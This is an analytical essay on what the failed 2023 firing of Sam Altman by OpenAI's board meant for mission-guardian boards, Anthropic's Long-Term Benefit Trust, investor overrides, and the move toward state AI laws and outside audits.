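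In the LessWrong debate, Ruby's story about lost credibility included officials in Washington who feared being associated with people worried about AI. The US government later made Paul Christiano, one of the best known of those people, head of safety at its main AI agency, a job he held from 2024 to 2026, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He then joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board. Toner now runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has about 50 staff and briefs lawmakers and government agencies. She already worked there in 2023, so her promotion mainly shows that colleagues who knew her still trusted her.

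These careers show that there was no general ban on people who worry about AI risk, but the failed removal could still have hurt them in less visible ways. For example, a company could have quietly stopped considering effective altruists for its board. Christiano and Toner are also unusually prominent, and a junior researcher with the same associations might have had more trouble.

### Boards that can overrule investors

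Less than two months before the firing, *Platformer*'s writer asked Toner on stage whether she would really stop OpenAI's work on AGI if she thought it necessary, and she demurred. The powers of a board like OpenAI's were still largely theoretical then. After the firing, *Platformer* concluded that OpenAI's board had "failed the institution".

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) reach a harsher conclusion about the whole design. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* examines what they call "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors and decide how much profit to sacrifice for a company's mission. They say only the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic.

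When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights, which they had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

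Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman was still in charge, he said, while the directors who cared about safety and leading researchers who shared their concerns had gone.

That overstates the similarity. The Ben & Jerry's directors turned a licence that could have lapsed into a permanent one. Altman was already running OpenAI, so the failure to remove him left its leadership unchanged. The researchers had several reasons to leave, and Kolter and Christiano have since brought safety expertise back to the board, though Christiano joined after Fried spoke. Fried also said that Altman had selected the current board, but the outgoing directors formally appointed its first three members.

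Fried and Reiter's comparison is more useful as a warning about design. Unilever and Microsoft had few contractual ways to restrain the guardians, but both got what they wanted by other means. Unilever sold the rights it controlled, and Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. A board that investors cannot remove is less secure than it looks if they can take away what it governs.

*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, focuses more on the employees, whom it describes as "irreplaceable". It takes Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. If so, the directors exposed a weakness that had developed over years of hiring and fundraising.

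This gives some support to the LessWrong commenter who was glad to see the "fig leaf" removed. Altman had cited the board's power to fire him as a safeguard, and people who believed him might have seen less need for other protection. But discovering a weakness helps only if someone acts on it. The attorneys general later secured a safety committee that can stop individual releases. It is unclear whether they demanded this because of the firing, though anyone negotiating over OpenAI in 2025 knew what had happened to the 2023 board.

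### What happened to Anthropic's trust

Anthropic announced its own body to protect its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. The trust can't have been a reaction to the firing, but Anthropic kept it afterwards when it could have dropped it, and the trust gained influence as the company grew. The business ethicist Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026.

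Anthropic then kept this arrangement in its stock market listing. Under its October 2026 prospectus, the trust holds a special class of shares with no financial value, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to work through the directors it chooses. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic was expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion, so investors' fear of a repeat of the OpenAI crisis was evidently limited.

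| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI in 2023 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians | Independent directors | Nonprofit board | Trust that elects most directors |
| Main power | Overrule Unilever on the social mission | Dismiss the chief executive | Choose and remove most directors |
| Formal way to overrule them | None that was easy to use | None for investors | Investors, or founders with employees (accounts differ) |
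| Result of first open conflict | Unilever overrode them | They reversed their decision within five days | No open conflict yet |

In June, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of investors could end Anthropic's trust and remove its directors. Fried approved of this "kill switch", arguing that guardians who know investors can throw them out will try not to go too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

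If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its founders and staff a formal version of the power that Altman and OpenAI's staff used in 2023. An open vote would at least be more orderly than the staff's threat to move to Microsoft. But the trust would be weakest in a dispute like the one OpenAI's directors faced, with a founder whom the staff supported. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

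Other founders have been less willing to accept guardians. According to Gioino, Fried and Reiter observe that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians. Both saw OpenAI's board fail up close, so their choice is probably the best evidence that the failure put people off. Still, founders rarely give anyone such power over them. If only one company had tried guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic, most founders would have avoided them whatever happened in November 2023.

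According to The Next Web, Murati said in June 2026 that too few people across the AI industry were making consequential decisions, and that she worried less about any leader's character than about the lack of structural checks. She argued that good people make bad decisions and that well-meaning organisations drift. She may have other checks in mind for her own company, but her remarks suggest that the firing didn't persuade her to rely on a trustworthy chief executive.

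### Concern about AI itself

One LessWrong commenter expected the firing to turn AI into a tribal issue sooner. That hadn't happened among American voters by November 2026. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. He also reports that 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Wiblin supports stronger rules, and poll results depend on how questions are worded, but majorities this large are inconsistent with a public that dismisses the risk.

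Politicians were more divided. President Trump opposed binding AI rules, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Yet the issue reached voters despite the companies' spending. The day after the congressional elections, Toner told The Verge that the industry's spending against candidates who talked about regulating AI had not worked very well.

Altman himself was calling for caution that month. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he called the race between developers bad and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". OpenAI had ruled out a stock market listing that year, citing safety. Altman had a commercial reason to question a competitor's safety the day before its expected listing, but he also thought this argument would appeal to his audience.

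This evidence dates from after the summer's accidents, which gave people new reasons to worry. It can't show whether the firing made officials less willing to listen in early 2024. Any damage the firing did to concern about AI risk had either faded by late 2026 or was too small to matter beside those accidents.

### From self-government to outside rules

In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that their failed attempt to make a private company answer to a mission showed that governments had to act too. They still thought they had been right to fire Altman. They wrote that senior leaders had brought them "grave concerns", including that he had created "a toxic culture of lying", BGR reports. They also pointed to the safety specialists who had since left and to the WilmerHale review. OpenAI had not explained how it decided from that review that Altman could stay, according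 to The Decoder's summary.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as the former directors left, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account and relied on WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal.

That finding matters for judging Altman, but it has little bearing on the argument about regulation. Even if Altman had been entirely honest and the old directors had misjudged him, outsiders would still have had to trust one set of directors or the other, because the evidence was private. Taylor and Summers might have read the review correctly, but the public had no way to check. Toner and McCauley's argument for outside oversight is strongest here because it doesn't depend on their being right about the firing.

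Toner made the point more generally in her November 2026 interview, saying that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, and that she therefore wants different structures and more people involved. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she called for companies to disclose their decisions and the risks they see, and for independent auditors to be able to check whether companies do what they claim.

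### Did lawmakers use the episode?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all came after the firing, but that does not show that the firing influenced them. A sponsor citing OpenAI's board to explain a bill would be much stronger evidence than a provision that merely resembles something Toner wanted, since people had proposed audits and safety disclosures for other reasons.

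Toner credits a more ordinary process for what happened in California. She told ChinaTalk in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the debate over SB 1047 was "awful", but that the following year the state convened a governor's panel, adopted its recommendations and passed a less controversial bill. Kokotajlo's support for SB 1047 personally links that bill to the firing, but he also had other complaints about OpenAI.

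The state laws also address a different part of the directors' problem. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that they cover safety plans and tests, independent evaluations and incident reports. Such rules could have helped a board that learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but they would not have stopped employees from threatening to leave when it fired Altman.

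Law can also make an AI developer harder to stop. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. To stop a model's training under the bill, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk and that no less restrictive measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also bar states from imposing many of their own rules. OpenAI's directors could have ordered a stop to work on AGI in 2023 without proving anything to a judge, but they could not have made the staff obey, and a court order would be much harder to ignore.

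### Did oversight move, or just disappear?

The failed removal may have taught companies to avoid boards like OpenAI's, or it may have moved oversight from directors to lawmakers and outside auditors. The first explanation fits Sutskever's and Murati's companies better than it fits Anthropic, which kept its Long-Term Benefit Trust through enormous growth. It also fits OpenAI poorly, since the nonprofit can still appoint directors and block releases after the 2025 restructuring, although state officials had to insist on some of those powers.

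The second reading better describes what happened after 2023, but the firing seems to have been a minor cause. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) base their case for new law on the summer's accidents, which happened while companies were developing and testing models, before release. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues from OpenAI's dismissal of its safety researchers that October. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. All of them had more recent evidence than the boardroom dispute, and most of it involved harm to people outside the company.

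The new auditors have better access in one respect than the old directors had. According to thezvi, the four groups that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, depending on what each needs. They can also question researchers. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, and someone with power inside OpenAI still has to act on what the auditors find.

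Christiano seems to accept this division of labour. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board to help its safety committee, yet in September he asked the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". He isn't asking for the trust that the 2023 board needed from employees and never got. The failed removal probably made founders somewhat warier of powerful boards and gave supporters of regulation an early example, but the accidents of 2026 did much more to make outside oversight urgent.

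### What a removal that held would have taught

If OpenAI had replaced Altman and kept most of its staff, other chief executives would have learned that a mission-bound board could dismiss them, and investors would have seen that a company could survive the dismissal. Safety-minded directors elsewhere could have made demands with more confidence, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might have become a model for other developers.

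If the firing had held, it could also have weakened the case for legislation. OpenAI and its competitors could have told legislators that self-government worked because a board had removed a powerful founder against investors' wishes. Toner and McCauley could not have cited OpenAI as a failed experiment in self-government. The board would still have depended on management for information, but fewer people might have noticed.

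If the directors had kept Altman out but lost most of the staff to Microsoft, people would have drawn a lesson closer to the one they actually drew. Founders could have concluded that a board needs the loyalty of senior staff before it needs more legal powers, and investors would have learned that they could get around a board by hiring the company's staff.

The worst result for safety-minded boards would have been for the firing to hold and OpenAI then to collapse. Suppose investors want an average return of $2 for every dollar they put into a company, and expect to lose everything if its board brings it down. If they put the chance of that at 5 percent, the company has to return $2.11 per dollar when it survives (2/0.95). If OpenAI's collapse had convinced them the chance was 40 percent, the figure would have been $3.33 (2/0.6). These numbers are invented, but they show how one disaster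 could have made such boards too expensive for a company that needed billions. Amazon and Google, which were already backing Anthropic, would have had good reason to demand a stronger power to override Anthropic's trust.

OpenAI's collapse would also have frightened chief executives, because it would have proved that the directors were willing to lose the company. But that fear would have helped only boards that already had the power to do the same, and few leading AI developers besides Anthropic had such a board. Effective altruists would have been blamed for wiping out the savings of hundreds of employees and closing a popular product. Some officials might have decided that six private individuals should never hold such power and written public rules instead. Others might have concluded that people worried about AI risk could not be trusted with any power. That conclusion would have been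 much closer to what Ruby feared than anything the failed removal produced.
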